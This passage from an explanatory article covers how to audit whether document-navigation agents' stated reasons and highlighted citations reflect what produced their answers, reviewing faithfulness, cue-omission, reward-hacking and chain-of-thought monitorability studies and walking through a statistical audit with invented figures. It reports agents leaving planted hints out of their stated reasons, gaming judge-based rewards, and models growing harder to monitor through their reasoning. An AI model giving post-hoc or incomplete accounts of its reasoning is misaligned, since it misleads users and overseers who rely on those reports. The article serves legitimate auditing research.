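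In a harder version, the file's status changed partway through the history. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B tended to act on the outdated status, moving the file in 17 pairs when it was now locked and in only 4 when it was now unlocked. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning fixed changed the decision to move the file in at most 2 pairs.

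Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found the same dependence in agents that moved around simple grids described in text. When the researchers inserted the beginning of the reasoning from a different decision and forced the agent to act, the action followed the inserted text. As the agents reasoned, their preferences for one action became sharper around a point of commitment, but changes in their beliefs about the grid did not consistently explain changes in preference. An action can therefore follow the written reasoning even when the agent's beliefs don't explain why it preferred that action.

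*Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that a model's activations before it writes any reasoning strongly predict whether it will call a tool. This can be true even if swapping the reasoning changes the action. A model could start out leaning towards a choice, write reasoning that agrees with it, and then follow that reasoning, even though the reasoning added little to the initial preference. An early prediction also doesn't prove that the model had finished deciding, because some choices are easy to predict from the prompt, whatever the model writes in between.

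These experiments bear on tool use in general but are fairly far from tree navigation. The file test used small models and a choice between moving a file and leaving it alone, whereas a navigating agent may compare eight summaries. No one appears to have published a swap test on a document tree. The existing results suggest that, in such a test, an agent given a reason for opening "Parking" would often open it. That would confirm that the agent's choices depend on its reasons, but not that the reasons it normally writes are true.

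### Influences that the reasons leave out

Cue tests address that second question. In 2025, Yanda Chen and other researchers at Anthropic ran them on reasoning models, which write out their thinking at length before they answer. The models often used a hint planted in the question without mentioning it.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) includes similar counts for agents that saw a note and then took an action. In most settings, the agents' text mentioned the note in at most 2% of these runs. This was the case for Kimi K2 Thinking, MiniMax M2.5, two Qwen3.5 models and nearly every setting of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, though the share was 18% for the larger gpt-oss model at high effort. The share was much higher for MiniMax M2.1 (47%), Kimi K3 (53%) and MiniMax M2 (72%).

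In another version of the task, the same two Qwen3.5 models cited a count of records in 85% to 100% of the runs in which they acted, so the low figures don't just reflect models that write very little. However, the counts for the note don't show that it influenced any model's action. A model that ignored the note had no reason to mention it, and the researchers searched for particular wording, so they may have missed paraphrases.

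An auditor can solve the first problem by also running the agent without the cue. Suppose that, over 100 questions about the lease, the agent opens "Parking" 3 times normally and 23 times when its summary is labeled "most viewed section". The label accounts for about 20 visits. Suppose also that the agent mentions the label in its stated reasons for 4 of the 23 visits and omits it for the other 19. At most 3 of those 19 would have happened anyway, assuming the label never stopped the agent from opening a section it would otherwise have opened. So for at least 16 of the 20 visits caused by the label, the agent's stated reason left out the label.

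The reordering replays from the previous section can serve as another cue test, with no extra runs. If the agent opens "Termination" more often when it comes first, the auditor can count how many of the stated reasons for those visits mention its position, and probably none will. Each test covers only the influence the auditor thought of, though, and an agent that mentions a label may still leave out another influence. The agent may also mention a label only to dismiss it, so a mention doesn't prove that the label affected the choice.

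### Measuring whether the text hangs together

Editing reasons takes many extra runs, so some researchers instead score the record an agent has already produced. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), Zhou, Feng and colleagues introduce VERITAS, which scores search agents in three places, and also use the scores as rewards in training. The agents' records alternate between written thoughts, search queries and retrieved text, and end with an answer. The table gives HotpotQA results for Search-R1, one of the agents that Khan and Bhuyan tested for citations.

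| Measure | What it checks | Method | Score out of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think–search | Whether the query follows from the thought before it | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.817 |
| Information–think | Whether the thought after a search makes proper use of the retrieved text | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge | 0.564 |
| Think–answer | Whether the last thought supports the answer | Search for the answer's wording in the thought | 0.774 |

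Search-R1's thoughts therefore reflected the retrieved text in only about 56% of the steps, and the best agent in the comparison, a version of ReSearch, reached 59%. The scores also depend on the method. When Zhou and colleagues used a classifier to decide whether the last thought implied the answer, the think–answer score fell from 0.774 to 0.461. They attribute the drop to the classifier, which often rejected short answers that fit the thought. The wording search also makes errors, because it misses paraphrases.

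An agent can use the evidence it retrieves and still get a low information–think score. On Natural Questions, a version of Search-R1 trained with an extra reward for correct formatting scored 0.241, compared with 0.685 for the ordinary version. Zhou and colleagues read some of its records and found that it often moved on to another query without discussing the text it had just retrieved. Yet it answered 48.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 48.0% for the ordinary version and 13.4% for a model answering directly, so the retrieved text almost certainly contributed to many of its correct answers.

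High scores can be misleading too. An agent that is already likely to answer "ninety days" when it opens clause 14 could score well on all three measures. They test only whether neighbouring parts of the record agree, and a model can easily write text that agrees with an answer it has already reached.

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, take a similar approach with a benchmark called SeekBench. Three experts labelled the steps in 190 agent records, and GPT-4.1-mini then labelled 28,493 more records with about 284,000 steps. The main score for a record is the share of its reasoning steps whose factual content the retrieved evidence supports:

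groundedness = (*G*₁ + *G*₂ + … + *G*ₙ) / *n*

where *G* is 1 for a supported step and 0 for any other, and *n* is the number of reasoning steps. Averaged over all records, the best score was only 0.27. It came from an ordinary Qwen model that had been shown a few examples, and every agent trained with reinforcement learning scored lower.

Scores varied widely with the type of step. Search-R1 scored 0.63 and another agent, ASearcher, scored 0.56 when summarising what they had found, but no agent reached 0.2 when planning what to do next. The planning result is the most relevant to tree navigation, because a navigating agent's reason for opening a section is a plan.

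Some of the weakness in planning may come from the definition, because a plan such as "I should look for the notice period" contains no fact for the evidence to support. Reasons for choosing a branch in a tree are easier to check, because they usually contain a claim about what a summary says, and the summary is in the saved prompt. An auditor can count how many of these claims are true. This would reveal misreadings that users would want to know about, but even a true claim doesn't show whether the agent chose the branch for that reason.

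SeekBench also measures how quickly agents recover from poor search results and whether they wait for good evidence before answering. The recovery measure counts a correct answer as a recovery even if the evidence was never sufficient, so an answer from memory can improve the score. The results on waiting are more useful here. Agents trained with reinforcement learning gave a final answer without reaching clear and sufficient evidence in 35% of records, compared with 63% for the original model. If the labels are right, those answers can't have rested on adequate evidence, so an auditor could begin with similar cases and look for what else supplied the answer.

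### Project Ariadne's flipped steps

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) replaces the first reasoning step of an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o with a step that contradicts it, lets the agent write the remaining steps again, and compares the new answer with the original. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rates the similarity of the two answers from 0 to 1. If they are similar enough and the contradiction was strong enough, the case counts as a violation, meaning that the change in reasoning had little effect on the answer.

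| Questions | Average similarity of answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that humans do not cause global warming, and it still reached almost the same answer as before (similarity 0.97). Khanzadeh concludes that written reasoning on factual questions is largely "Reasoning Theater" and the answers come from what the model learned in training.

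The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion. The paper describes a data set of 500 questions, but elsewhere gives an overall violation rate of 76.7% for 30 audited records. The rates in the table can't all come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 science questions and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12 general knowledge questions. The paper also doesn't give the similarity threshold that separates a violation from a changed answer.

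The study also has no placebo edit and doesn't report how often the agent's answers change when it runs again without an edit. Some of the 80% of mathematics answers that changed might have changed anyway.

A bigger problem is that the agent could correct the error. Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. If it wrote that the premise was wrong and then gave the usual answer, its new reasoning explains that answer. In Mahale's terms, the test measures the total effect of the first step, including any later correction by the agent. To find out whether the agent's answer depends on its reasoning, experimenters would have to keep the contradictory reasoning in place until the agent answers.

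The same procedure would misjudge a tree reader. Suppose an auditor replaces the agent's first reason with the statement that "Termination" has nothing to do with notice. The agent opens "Parking", finds nothing, goes back and reads clause 14. The test records a violation because the answer is still "ninety days", even though the agent has only recovered from a mistake that the auditor introduced.

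The difference between subject areas is more convincing than the individual rates. Answers to math questions changed far more often than answers to factual ones, which makes sense if the model can recall a fact but has to work out a sum.

### When a written reason is harder to fake

The best argument for written reasoning rests on that difference. If a task is too hard for a model to do without writing down intermediate results, the model has to use what it writes, and reasoning made up for show would lead to wrong answers. The harder version of the file experiment fits this argument. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B usually acted on the wrong status, and with reasoning its actions depended almost entirely on the text.

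People who monitor AI systems for misbehaviour also have less need for a complete explanation. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, argue that most practical purposes don't require proof that written reasoning is faithful. They care whether someone who reads it can detect what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective for this than looking only at its actions and outputs.

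A tree reader's reasons can be useful in the same way. If the agent writes that it is opening a section because it covers residential leases, a tenant with an office lease can see that something has gone wrong, whether or not that reason produced the choice. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly treats faithfulness as a separate question. It proposes scoring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the reasoning includes every step needed to reach the answer.

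Some evidence also suggests that models are bad at disguising their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models from several companies struggled to control what they wrote in their reasoning when instructed to. Larger models had somewhat more control, but control declined when models reasoned for longer or were trained further after the initial stage.

Later evidence is less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase this control. It also found that models reason better without writing anything down when their base model has lower perplexity (predicts text more accurately). OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for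 chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that the properties that make monitoring possible, including visible reasoning on hard problems, are generally weakening.

A navigation step that needed a written reason in 2023 may not need one now. Chen and colleagues found that reasons helped only their strongest model, but a much stronger model may compare eight summaries just as well without writing anything. Most navigation steps are also easy. An agent rarely has to work anything out to see that a question about notice belongs under "Termination", so the argument that models rely on their written reasoning for hard steps gives little support to the view that the reason it writes there produced the choice.

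A displayed reason also differs in purpose from the reasoning in most of these studies, because the system writes it for users to read. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training a model's final outputs to look good can affect the reasoning before them, even if nobody scores that reasoning. In a tree reader, the stated reason is part of the output, so a company that trains its agent on users' ratings of the display would directly reward reasons that people find plausible.

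An auditor can find the steps where the argument from difficulty applies by comparing the agent's choices with and without a written reason. Suppose the lease has an amendment that changes the notice period for tenants who moved in after a certain date. To choose between the original lease and the amendment, the agent has to work out the move-in date from two other dates. If it picks the right branch in 95% of runs with a reason and 60% without one, its choice probably depends on the calculation it writes down. The auditor can test this by changing one of the dates in the written reason and checking whether the agent opens the other branch. If the agent opens "Termination" at the next step in 99% of runs either way, it didn't need the reason it gave, however sensible that reason was.

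## Designs that make the display match what was used

A company can use an audit to measure how often its display is wrong. It can also design the system to allow fewer of these errors, mostly by controlling what goes into the answer call or by checking the answer before the user sees it.

### Answering in a fresh call

In the lease example, the agent writes "ninety days" while its prompt may still contain summaries, rejected clauses and its own notes. The program can instead start a new call that contains only the question and the passages it will display. The answer then can't depend on a summary or an undisplayed clause, because neither is in the prompt. The agent can still navigate with summaries and carried text. NavTree, by Jayraj and colleagues, applies the same principle by passing only original text to the answering model.

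Diehl and Lim (2026), in *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction*, tested a fresh call with an agent that reads Wikipedia paragraphs that aren't arranged in a tree. The agent sees a question and a list of titles, and can open at most six paragraphs. As it reads, it keeps one list of what it still needs to know and another of what it has concluded. The program stores an exact copy of every sentence the agent reads. When the search ends, a new call gives the same model the question and the stored sentences, but not the lists or the agent's answer.

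In one example, the agent had to name the aunt of Humphrey, 2nd Earl of Buckingham. It read that Eleanor de Bohun was his mother and that Mary de Bohun was Eleanor's sister, but it still gave a wrong answer, while the fresh call answered Mary.

Across three benchmarks and two small models, this method scored 8.3 to 32.8 points higher than an ordinary agent on word overlap with the correct answer. When the agent had to search 5.23 million paragraphs, the fresh call scored 21.2 points higher than the agent's own answers with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.9 points higher with Claude Haiku 4.5. But the agent's prompts left out some of the text it had read earlier, while the fresh call included all of it. Some of the gain may come from restoring that text rather than from removing the agent's reasoning. Still, the results suggest that a builder can leave the agent's notes out of the answer call without losing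 accuracy.

The method averaged 4.85 model calls per question, compared with 3.24 for the ordinary agent. Each call also processed more text, so the method cost 2.4 times as much ($0.0074 against $0.0031).

A fresh call can't recover text that the search missed. Of the 2,758 answers that didn't exactly match the reference, 45% came from runs in which the agent had missed at least one necessary paragraph. In a tree reader, the call would also fail on questions that only a summary answers, such as the one about the theme of the RAPTOR story. It also doesn't remove the influence of the model's memory, or of a summary that led the agent to open clause 14 and ignore the clause on ground-floor offices.

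### Choosing the quotation first

A fresh call may still leave the user with a whole page to check. In quote-first generation, the model selects exact words from the document and then writes its answer from them. In *Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), the model copies out relevant phrases, and a program looks them up in the source and drops any it can't find. The model then groups the remaining phrases and writes one sentence of the answer from each group, and the phrases in that group serve as the sentence's citations.

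Human annotators compared a shorter version, which plans and writes in one call, with a system that cites whole documents.

| | Sentences fully supported | Time to check |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions, quote-first | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Answers to questions, whole documents cited | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| Summaries, quote-first | 79.9% | 22 seconds |
| Summaries, whole documents cited | 89.3% | 47 seconds |

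The quote-first answers were rated slightly less helpful, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 4.7.

The method gives a weaker guarantee than its name suggests. The model writes from a prompt that contains the source documents with the selected phrases marked, so it can also read the surrounding text. Annotators found 109 sentences that their citations did not fully support. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence as the cited phrase or the next one, where the model had probably read them. A builder who wants the answer to depend only on the selected phrases has to remove the surrounding text, which risks cutting a condition such as "for leases longer than five years".

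Some newer systems select source text instead of writing an answer. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers with exact passages from them. In *SafeLLM* (2026), which concerns safety-critical guidelines, one prompt asks the model only for the numbers of the relevant lines. If a program then prints those lines, the model can't add a fact from memory, though its memory can still affect which lines it picks. This design suits a tenant's question about a notice period, but it can't give the total annual cost, which no clause states.

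If the model copies the words itself, a program has to check them. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) reports that 90.12% of 5.4 million quotations about plants and animals matched the source text exactly. Nearly half of the failures could be quotations from a part of the database that the check didn't search. *GRACE* (2026) describes another kind of false alarm, in quotations from Canadian law. The model often joined the opening of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between, so the checking program accepts a quotation if every fragment appears word for word in the act. In a lease, that rule would also accept a version of clause 14 without its five-year condition, so the display should at least mark the gap.

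### Checking the answer before showing it

The program can run the removal and keep-only tests on every answer, but it needs a rule for answers that fail. An answer that stays the same when clause 14 is removed may still be correct, because another page repeats the notice period or the model can supply it without the document. Withholding all such answers would discard correct ones. If the clause supports the answer, a label such as "The model gave the same answer without this clause" gives the user more information. If the clause alone doesn't produce the answer, the program should look for other passages to display. Withholding the answer makes most sense when no displayed passage supports it.

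The builder can't leave that decision to the model. In *EchoSpec* (2026), researchers gave a Qwen model the same training as Search-R1 and tested it on questions whose evidence they had deleted. The model declined to answer 47% of these questions before training, but only 3% to 14% within 100 training steps.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, run both tests at answer time to choose between citations. The model first writes a statement and then proposes ten possible citations for it, each a set of sentences from the document. The program scores each set by adding two changes in log-probability:

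drop = log *p*(statement | full text) − log *p*(statement | text without the cited sentences)

hold = log *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − log *p*(statement | full text)

The full-text terms cancel, which leaves

reward = log *p*(statement | cited sentences only) − log *p*(statement | text without the cited sentences)

In the earlier example, the model gave "ninety days" a probability of 0.80 with clause 14 alone and 0.35 without it, so citing the clause scores log(0.80/0.35) = 0.83. The score also accounts for repeated facts. The lease states the rent twice, in clause 4 and in the table on the first page. Citing only clause 4 scores log(0.85/0.85) = 0, because the model can still get the rent from the table. Citing both scores log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20.

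If the model would give the same answer whatever the document says, every citation scores about zero, but the program still picks the highest-scoring one. A builder could make the display show no source when every score is close to zero, provided that the candidates include all copies of a repeated fact.

Chuang and colleagues applied the method to an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to cite sentences. Choosing the best of ten candidate citations raised citation quality from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100 without changing the answers. GPT-4o scored the citations by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement, so the scores measure support, while the reward used to choose the citations measures reliance.

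Other recent systems check only whether the cited text supports the claim. *AtomCite* (2026) describes a program that compares each claim with both the text and the image of the cited page. If the page doesn't support the claim, the program searches up to two pages on either side. It then keeps the citation, changes the page number, removes the claim or flags a conflict. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) describes a similar correction. A model had written that certain attacks are used to identify leaks of sensitive information, but the passage it cited said only that some training data is sensitive. The program found another passage, about how models leak information, and moved the citation there.

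A corrected citation helps a reader verify the claim, but it is post-rationalised by design, because the program chose the passage after the model wrote the sentence. A display that uses corrected citations should label them "supporting passage found afterwards", and the log should keep the model's original citation.

### Showing everything in the answer prompt

A builder can also display the whole answer prompt, with summaries and notes marked as model-written. This takes no extra model calls and strengthens the claim that nothing else in the document mattered, since the user can see every piece of text that could have supplied the answer. A tenant who sees "ninety days" in both a summary and clause 14 knows there are two possible sources, but not which one the model used.

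Showing everything in the prompt gives the reader more to check. VistaTree's prompts can contain 32 page images, and the checking times above suggest how much longer people need when a citation covers more text. A practical compromise is to show the highlighted passage first and list the rest in an expandable section below it. Even then, the display may be incomplete if the model reasons at length before answering and the provider doesn't return that reasoning.

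### Training on removal effects

Scoring ten citations for every statement is slow, so Chuang and colleagues also trained the model to produce better citations directly. They generated answers for about 2,000 document-question pairs and trained the model to prefer the best-of-ten citations to its original ones. Citation quality rose to 77.9 without extra work at answer time, and to 79.1 when they also chose the best of ten. Answer correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8.

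The model could also have learned the shortcut of citing more text, because the preferred citations tended to be slightly longer. In a first version, average citation length grew from 83.5 to 152.9 tokens, and citation quality on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. Chuang and colleagues fixed this by making the preferred and rejected citations the same length during training, which raised the HotpotQA score to 71.5.

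They also trained an ordinary Llama model on citations produced with ContextCite, to avoid using human or commercial citation data. The model's answer correctness fell from 71.7 to 64.6, which they say is probably because the training data contained no general instructions.

SelfCite trains a model to report its sources better. Its reward scores citations for statements the model has already written, so it does little to make the model rely more on the document.

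### Whether a judge's reward teaches reliance

Zhou and colleagues try to change how an agent uses what it reads. Answer-only rewards had not made agents' citations detectably harder to move in Khan and Bhuyan's tests, and VERITAS adds rewards for individual turns. It starts from the same Qwen model as Search-R1 and uses

reward = *E* + 0.05 *I* + 0.02 *A*

where *E* is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, *I* is the information–think score for use of the retrieved text, and *A* is the think–answer score for agreement between the last thought and the answer. To calculate *I* during training, Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate 24,000 judgements by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave no reward for queries that follow from the preceding thought, since Search-R1 already did well on that measure.

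| Average over seven sets of questions | Search-R1 | VERITAS | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of retrieved text | 0.608 | 0.693 | 14% |
| Agreement of thought and answer | 0.808 | 0.870 | 7.7% |
| Correct answers | 43.1% | 44.5% | 3% |

The first gain is hard to interpret because the same model gave the reward and judged the result. The judge's labels matched a human's on 91 of 100 examples, but those examples came from Search-R1, before any agent had been trained on the judge's rewards. The judge also never removes a passage to see whether the answer changes, so an agent could earn the reward and still answer from memory.

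Agents do seem to learn to satisfy such judges. In one version, Zhou and colleagues applied the reward for using retrieved text from the start of training instead of phasing it in after the first pass through the data. Compared with the phased version, this version scored higher on that measure (0.766 vs. 0.697) but had lower accuracy (43.3% vs. 44.7%), which they call reward hacking. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a clearer case, in which a judge checked an agent's cited pages against a list of facts. Without a further check that the facts were connected to the answer, agents learned to find things that satisfied individual facts but were unrelated to the answer.

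A reward from a judge can still increase an agent's reliance on retrieved text. In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained agents with several rewards and then ran an altered-fact test on Natural Questions. One reward came from GPT-5, which judged whether the evidence in a completed run supported the answer. For their own reward, they removed the retrieved text from sample runs just before the answer, recorded whether the answer changed, and trained a small predictor to estimate this from the agent's activations. A correct answer gets a higher reward if it seems to depend on the retrieved text and the agent probably couldn't have given it closed-book.

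| Reward used in training | Kept the old answer, 3B model | Kept the old answer, 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted to search) | 6.9% | 6.1% |
| Search-R1's reward for correct answers | 4.9% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Predicted effect of deletion | 3.4% | 2.8% |

The judge's reward produced most of the improvement that the deletion reward did. The table's percentages cover only questions that each agent had searched for and answered correctly, so the agents weren't compared on exactly the same questions. In a separate check, people reviewed answers to the same 600 questions and found 35.5% both correct and supported with the judge's reward, and 36.0% with the deletion reward. On the smaller model, the deletion reward gave higher accuracy, 45.3% compared with 40.2%.

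A deletion-based reward also requires refitting the predictor during training. Without refitting, the predictor's score for distinguishing answers that depended on the evidence fell to about 0.6 by training step 150, where guessing scores 0.5. Refitting it every 25 steps kept the score at almost 0.9. Whatever the reward, the only good evidence that training with it made the agent rely on the evidence is a test on the finished agent that actually removes the text or alters a fact in it. Zhou and colleagues report neither test for VERITAS.

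These agents search Wikipedia or the web, not document trees. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) describes the reward that would transfer most naturally to tree navigation. It compares how likely the agent's next thought and query are when the retrieved text is visible and when it is hidden. An agent reading a tree could be rewarded in the same way for opening "Termination" because of the summary's content. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) describes a less direct reward, based on how altering the cited evidence changes the model's prediction that the evidence is helpful, rather than how it changes the model's answer.

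### What each design costs per question

Suppose the lease agent makes four navigation calls and one answer call, and its answer is one sentence with one highlighted passage.

| Design | Extra calls | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 5 |
| Fresh answer call replacing the usual one | 0 | 5 |
| Fresh answer call after the agent has given its own answer | 1 | 6 |
| Quotation selected first, answer written in a separate call | 1 | 6 |
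| Whole answer prompt displayed | 0 | 5 |
| Another model checks support | 1 | 6 |
| Removal and keep-only tests, one run each | 2 | 7 |
| The same, with a closed-book run and a placebo edit | 4 | 9 |
| SelfCite's choice among ten citations | about 20 | about 25 |
| Twenty runs with the passage and twenty without | 39 | 44 |
| Model trained in advance to cite or search better | 0 | 5 |

The number of calls is only a rough guide to price. If the answer prompt has 10,000 tokens and the passage has 1,000, the removal test processes about 9,000 tokens and the keep-only test about 1,000, so the input for both costs about as much as the input for one more answer call. About half of SelfCite's extra calls output only a short list of sentence numbers.

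Some of the designs need fewer calls when combined. If a fresh answer call contains only the question and clause 14, it is already a keep-only test. Removing the clause leaves only the question, so the removal test and the closed-book run are the same call. One extra call, bringing the total to six, then shows whether the model would have said "ninety days" without the lease. If the answer call contains three passages, removing each one separately takes three extra calls.

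None of these calls tests the path. A replay from the root takes about five calls, and the unchanged replay needed for comparison takes about five more. A company would probably do that only for a sample of questions.

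## A worked example: auditing one system on 200 questions

Suppose a company sells a tree reader for office leases and wants to publish a claim about its highlighted passages. An auditor collects 200 questions, one about each of 200 leases. Every question asks for a number, a date or a name, so the auditor can change that fact later. The system highlights one passage per answer. The audit's figures are invented, but the arithmetic would be the same for a real system.

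The audit measures whether answers change, not whether they are correct. If the system wrongly answers "sixty days" both with and without the highlighted passage, the audit counts that answer as unchanged.

### The runs, in order

Before the first run, the auditor writes down what will count as the same answer and which result will be the main one. Khan and Bhuyan also fixed their main measure in writing before they scored anything. A program can match "90 days" with "ninety days", but deciding whether "three months" is the same answer takes judgement. If a language model makes these decisions, the auditor should compare a sample of them with human judgements. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) recommends this check.

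| Run | What the model receives | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Original | The system's normal prompts, all saved | 200 answers |
| 2. Unchanged rerun | The saved answer prompt | 16 answers change |
| 3. Placebo edit | The same prompt without an irrelevant clause of similar length | 18 change |
| 4. Removal | The same prompt without the highlighted passage | 118 change, 82 survive |
| 5. Closed-book, for the 82 survivors | The question alone | 46 come back |
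| 6. Summaries-only, for the other 36 | The saved prompt without any original text from the lease | 22 come back, 14 don't |
| 7. Keep-only | The question and the highlighted passage | 150 come back, 104 of them among the 118 |
| 8. Altered fact | The full prompt, with the fact changed in the highlighted passage only | 128 follow the new fact, 52 keep the old answer, 20 give a third |

The saved record should include the prompts and answers, along with the model version, provider and all settings. According to the International Network's guide, logs without these details may be impossible to interpret or reproduce later. The guide also advises starting with a small run to catch mistakes, which here might mean taking ten questions through all eight steps.

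The auditor does the unchanged rerun and the placebo early because they show whether the later results can be interpreted. If 80 answers had changed in the unchanged rerun, the auditor would need several runs of each version before going on. The 16 that did change probably include many for which the model gave similar probabilities to more than one answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that variation between identical runs significantly affects words to which the model gives a probability of 0.2 to 0.8, but barely affects words with a probability near 0 or 1.

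An audit also needs cases where the right result is known. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) adapts an earlier method that compared two samples from the same model, where any difference must be noise, and also included changes with a known effect. Here, the unchanged rerun measures the noise. For a known effect, the auditor could add ten invented leases, each with an odd term, such as a 73-day notice period, that appears only in the highlighted passage. If the system still gives the odd terms after those passages are removed, the program has probably left copies of them in the prompt.

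Runs 2 to 8 take 1,118 calls. The original run took 1,000, assuming four navigation calls and one answer call per question, so the audit roughly doubles the number of calls.

### Removal compared with the placebo

Removing the highlighted passage changed 118 of 200 answers, or 59%. The placebo changed 18, or 9%, so the net effect of removal is 50 percentage points. Rerunning the model with no edit changed 8%, which suggests that most of the placebo's changes came from the rerun rather than from the edit.

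Both edits used the same questions, so the auditor can compare them question by question.

| | Placebo changed the answer | Placebo left it the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal changed the answer | 13 | 105 | 118 |
| Removal left it the same | 5 | 77 | 82 |
| Total | 18 | 182 | 200 |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for two versions of a prompt. Each question gets a difference *d*, which is 1 if only removal changed the answer, −1 if only the placebo did, and 0 otherwise. The standard error, a measure of how far the average difference might be off by chance, is

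SE = √[ Σ(*d* − *d̄*)² / (*n* − 1) / *n* ]

where *d̄* is the average difference and *n* is the number of questions. Here *d̄* = (105 − 5)/200 = 0.50. The squared deviations add up to 60, so SE = √(60/199/200) = 0.039. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the average, from about 42 to 58 points. That is as wide as the interval Jain and Vedam obtained for removal with 200 real questions.

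Pairing usually makes such intervals narrower, because two models tend to get the same questions wrong. Here it only reduces the margin from 7.9 points to 7.6, because the answers that changed under the placebo were only slightly more likely than the rest to change under removal.

McNemar's test is a simpler check that uses only the 110 answers that changed under one edit and not the other. If removal and the placebo had the same effect, these answers would split about evenly, and a split of 105 to 5 would be practically impossible by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free program that runs the test from a table of results and also computes the intervals used in this audit.

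The net effect is a difference between two rates, so it doesn't show which answers relied on the passage. If removal causes about as many chance changes as the placebo does, between 100 and 118 answers depended on the passage. The auditor should start further checks with the 13 questions whose answers changed under both edits, running each several times with and without the passage.

### A verdict for each answer

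The removal and keep-only runs divide the answers by whether the passage was needed and whether it was enough. The closed-book and summaries-only runs then sort the answers that didn't need the passage. The last two columns show how altering the fact affected each group.

| Verdict on the highlighted passage | Answers | Followed the altered fact | Kept the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed and enough | 104 (52%) | 97 | 2 |
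| Needed but not enough | 14 (7%) | 7 | 1 |
| Not needed; the model's memory could have supplied the answer | 46 (23%) | 20 | 22 |
| Not needed; summaries or notes could have supplied it | 22 (11%) | 3 | 17 |
| Not needed; other source unknown | 14 (7%) | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 200 | 128 | 52 |

The first row is the best result for the company. All three tests agree for 97 of these 104 answers. The two answers that kept the old value may have come from memory.

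For the 14 answers in the second row, the highlight is incomplete. The company could fix this by also highlighting the other text the model needed.

The model could have produced the 46 answers in the third row without the lease, but it followed the altered passage for 20 of them, so not all 46 came from memory. The 22 answers that kept the old value are more worrying, because a tenant whose lease departs from the usual terms could get the usual answer with the contradicting clause highlighted beside it.

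In the fourth row, most answers kept the old value. The summaries still contained that value, so the auditor should repeat the run with the summaries altered too.

The last row probably contains answers that the lease states twice. The agent still gave these answers after one passage was removed, but not after all the original text was removed, so they most likely came from another original passage. The auditor can check this by removing every copy at once. A few of the 14 may also be due to chance.

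For the share of answers in the first row, the auditor can use a Wilson interval, which suits yes-or-no results:

[ *p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*² ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.52, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 45% to 59%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated results. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it at close to their stated rate. At 104 out of 200, the two methods agree to the nearest percentage point. They differ more for small shares, such as 14 out of 200, where the standard interval is 3.5% to 10.5% and the Wilson interval is 4.2% to 11.4%.

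### What 200 questions can establish

These intervals describe how the system would do on other leases and questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes this from performance on the test questions. A company that cared only about these 200 questions could use a narrower interval, because the only uncertainty would come from variation between runs. A claim on a product page is about customers' leases, so it needs the wider interval.

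The wider interval also assumes that the questions are independent, so the auditor asked about 200 different leases. Ten questions about each of 20 leases would be easier to write but would provide less information, since one badly built tree could spoil all ten questions about its lease. Qiu (2026) measured this effect on school mathematics problems in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws of 100 problems from 100 templates, but by 9.2 points when each draw had ten problems from each of ten templates.

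Survey researchers estimate how much wider an interval should be with the factor

√(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

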